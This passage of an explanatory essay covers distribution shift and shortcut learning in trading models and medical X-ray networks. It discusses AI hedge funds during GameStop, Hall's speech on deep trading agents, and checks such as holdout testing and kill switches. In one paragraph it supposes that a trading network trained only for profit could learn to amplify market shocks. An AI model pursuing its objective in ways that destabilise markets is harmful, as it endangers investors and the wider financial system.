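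Training on only one kind of market puts little pressure on a system to learn such categories. A market maker, for example, offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices. As long as buyers and sellers are equally common, its purchases and sales roughly cancel out. When 80% of incoming orders come from buyers, it keeps selling and soon risks a large loss if the price rises. *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026) reports that a simulated market maker trained on balanced orders did worse when the balance shifted. A conventional mathematical strategy also did worse, so this weakness isn't limited to systems that learn.

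The mix of rises, falls and flat periods in real markets also shifts over time. In the cryptocurrency data of *UQ-LOB* (2026), it differed between the training and test periods, most of all for bitcoin, the most heavily traded currency in the set.

### Shocks in real markets

Real disruptions are harder to learn from because nobody can repeat them with a different system. In January 2021, small investors who had organised on Reddit drove up the prices of GameStop and a few other unpopular shares. Kahn (2021) reports in *The ‘stonks’ market caught the A.I. algorithms off guard, too* that an index of 16 hedge funds run largely by AI lost 3.38% that month, compared with a 1.11% loss for the S&P 500. It was the hedge fund index's worst month since it began in 2010.

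These funds used learned models, but the link with GameStop is a guess. Most of the funds were flat or slightly down. A few lost more than 10%, possibly because they held small American companies, and pulled the index down. Kahn also cites a study in which AI-run funds returned 34% over three years, against 12% for hedge funds in general. One bad month does not cancel out that return, and it does not show which categories the models had learned.

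Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, recalls an older case from his first years as a trader. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose founders included Nobel prize winners, almost collapsed in 1998 after a financial crisis in Russia, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. The fund's estimates of how much it could lose did not include data going back to 1987, a year of violent price swings. Its models were conventional statistics rather than neural networks, but any estimate based on calm years has the same problem.

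### Deep trading agents

Hall gave this speech as an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, though he was speaking for himself. He discussed what he calls deep trading agents, neural networks that would choose and execute trades. He stressed that he was describing a possible future and had seen nothing of the kind in the market. He cited a Dutch survey that found trading firms widely used machine learning, but mostly simple methods such as linear regression.

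One worry is that a tiny change in prices could flip a trading network from "buy" to "strong sell", much as invisible changes to a photograph can flip an image classifier. A person can see at once that the classifier is wrong about the photograph, but would find it very hard to tell whether the trading network had made an error or found a real pattern that no one else had.

Hall also expects the agents to become more alike. If one kind of model makes more money than the rest, investors will move their money to it. As more money follows the same strategy, each trader has to borrow more to earn the same return, which makes a sudden change more dangerous. Human traders each understand only part of the market, and Hall suspects that the differences in what they miss help keep it stable. If most traders used similar networks, the networks might all lack the same category and make the same mistake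 at the same time. Hall accepts this isn't inevitable, since networks with different data and time horizons could turn out as varied as people.

His other main concern is the goal a network is trained on. If that goal is only profit, and the network earns most when markets are unstable, it could learn to trade in a way that makes a shock worse. This could happen even if the network had every category it needed.

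### When a better score carries over

Scores on familiar data are still useful, because systems that do better on familiar data often do better on new data as well, a pattern that researchers call "accuracy on the line". Prata and colleagues' results fit this pattern fairly well. The rank correlation between the 15 designs' scores on the Finnish data and on the American shares works out at about 0.85 for 2021 and 0.80 for 2022, although a design called DLA fell from second place to eighth in 2022. The gap between the best and worst designs also narrowed, from about 42 points on the Finnish data to only 8 points on the American shares in July 2021. Somebody who chose a design by its Finnish score would still have chosen well, but would have greatly overestimated how it would perform on the American shares.

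In Zech and colleagues' experiment with the five training sets, the higher a network scored on familiar patients, the lower it scored in Indiana, without exception. An Indiana hospital that chose the network with the best published score would therefore have picked the least accurate one for its own patients.

The two studies differ in where the better scores came from. A design that extracts more information from an order book can also do so in another market, but a network that scored better by recognising Mount Sinai's scanners loses that advantage at hospitals without them. A buyer can't tell from the score alone which kind of improvement she is paying for.

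### What to check before relying on a system

A hospital considering the pneumothorax network could first test it on untreated patients, who have the disease but no chest tube, and on recovered patients who still have a tube. It would need more than a few such cases, because a network that misses 10% of them has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right (0.9¹⁰), but only a 4% chance of getting 30 right.

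The check works only if somebody has thought to look for the tube. Saliency maps can suggest possible shortcuts, as they did for DeGrave and colleagues, but they show which parts of an image affect a network's output, not which features in those parts matter. If a map highlights the lungs, the network may be responding to disease or to the brightness of the film. Researchers can also test the data before training a diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks trained to identify COVID-19 patients from a single irrelevant feature, such as the sharpness of the picture. They succeeded on COVIDx, a popular dataset compiled by computer scientists, and failed on three datasets curated by medical professionals. These tests cover only the features that somebody has trained a network to use.

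A user can also change something that shouldn't matter and check whether the answer stays the same. Swapping the left–right markers is one such test, and planting one-share orders far from the best price was another. A network that gives everyone the same answer would pass, so this check means little without a test of accuracy. The tester also has to be sure that the change is irrelevant, because blurring an X-ray slightly may look harmless and still hide a small leak of air.

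Testing on a whole hospital, company or year that was absent from training requires no theory about what the proxy might be. It is probably the most useful single check, and it exposed the problem in both of the main X-ray studies. Its weakness is that some proxies also work in the new setting. If men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both the old and the new hospital, a network that recognises a patient's sex will gain from it in both. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise sex in X-rays from new hospitals, and that differences in how patients were positioned carried over between their two datasets. Some of the 0.70 and 0.76 may therefore come from proxies too. One successful test is also weak evidence that a system will work elsewhere. The Mount Sinai network did roughly as well in Indiana as at home, but clearly worse at the NIH, and KataGo's defences against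 some rings often failed against others.

If the checks cover only certain conditions, a cautious user will stay within them. A hospital might use a network only for adult inpatients whose X-rays come from one model of scanner. But it is hard to know which conditions matter. Restricting a network to Mount Sinai may not be strict enough, because the hospital's own departments differed enough for a network to tell them apart, and the performance of Shenouda and colleagues' network declined within one institution. A rule about scanners would not have guarded against a change in the patients.

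An automatic alarm for unfamiliar inputs doesn't reliably solve this. A simple version compares the network's representation of a new input with its representations of the training data, and warns the user if none are similar. This alarm can't detect differences that the representation leaves out. Suppose the tube network represents each X-ray with two numbers, 1 or 0 for whether there is a tube and a value for brightness. An untreated patient gets (0, 0.5), the same as many healthy people in the training data, so there is no warning. A healthy person whose underexposed X-ray looks unusually bright gets (0, 0.9), which sets off the alarm. An alarm that compares the raw pictures avoids this problem, but it may react mostly to differences unrelated to disease.

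The network's confidence is not a reliable sign that its answer is correct. Hall mentions a well-known photograph of a panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon with extremely high confidence after an invisible change to the image.

Hall recommends repeatedly testing trading systems under deliberately difficult market conditions for as long as they are in use, limiting their losses, and including a switch that lets a person turn them off. Unlike the other checks, a loss limit works even when nobody knows what has gone wrong, but it acts only after money has been lost. If many firms set similar limits, a fall in prices can also make them all sell at once, which pushes prices down further.
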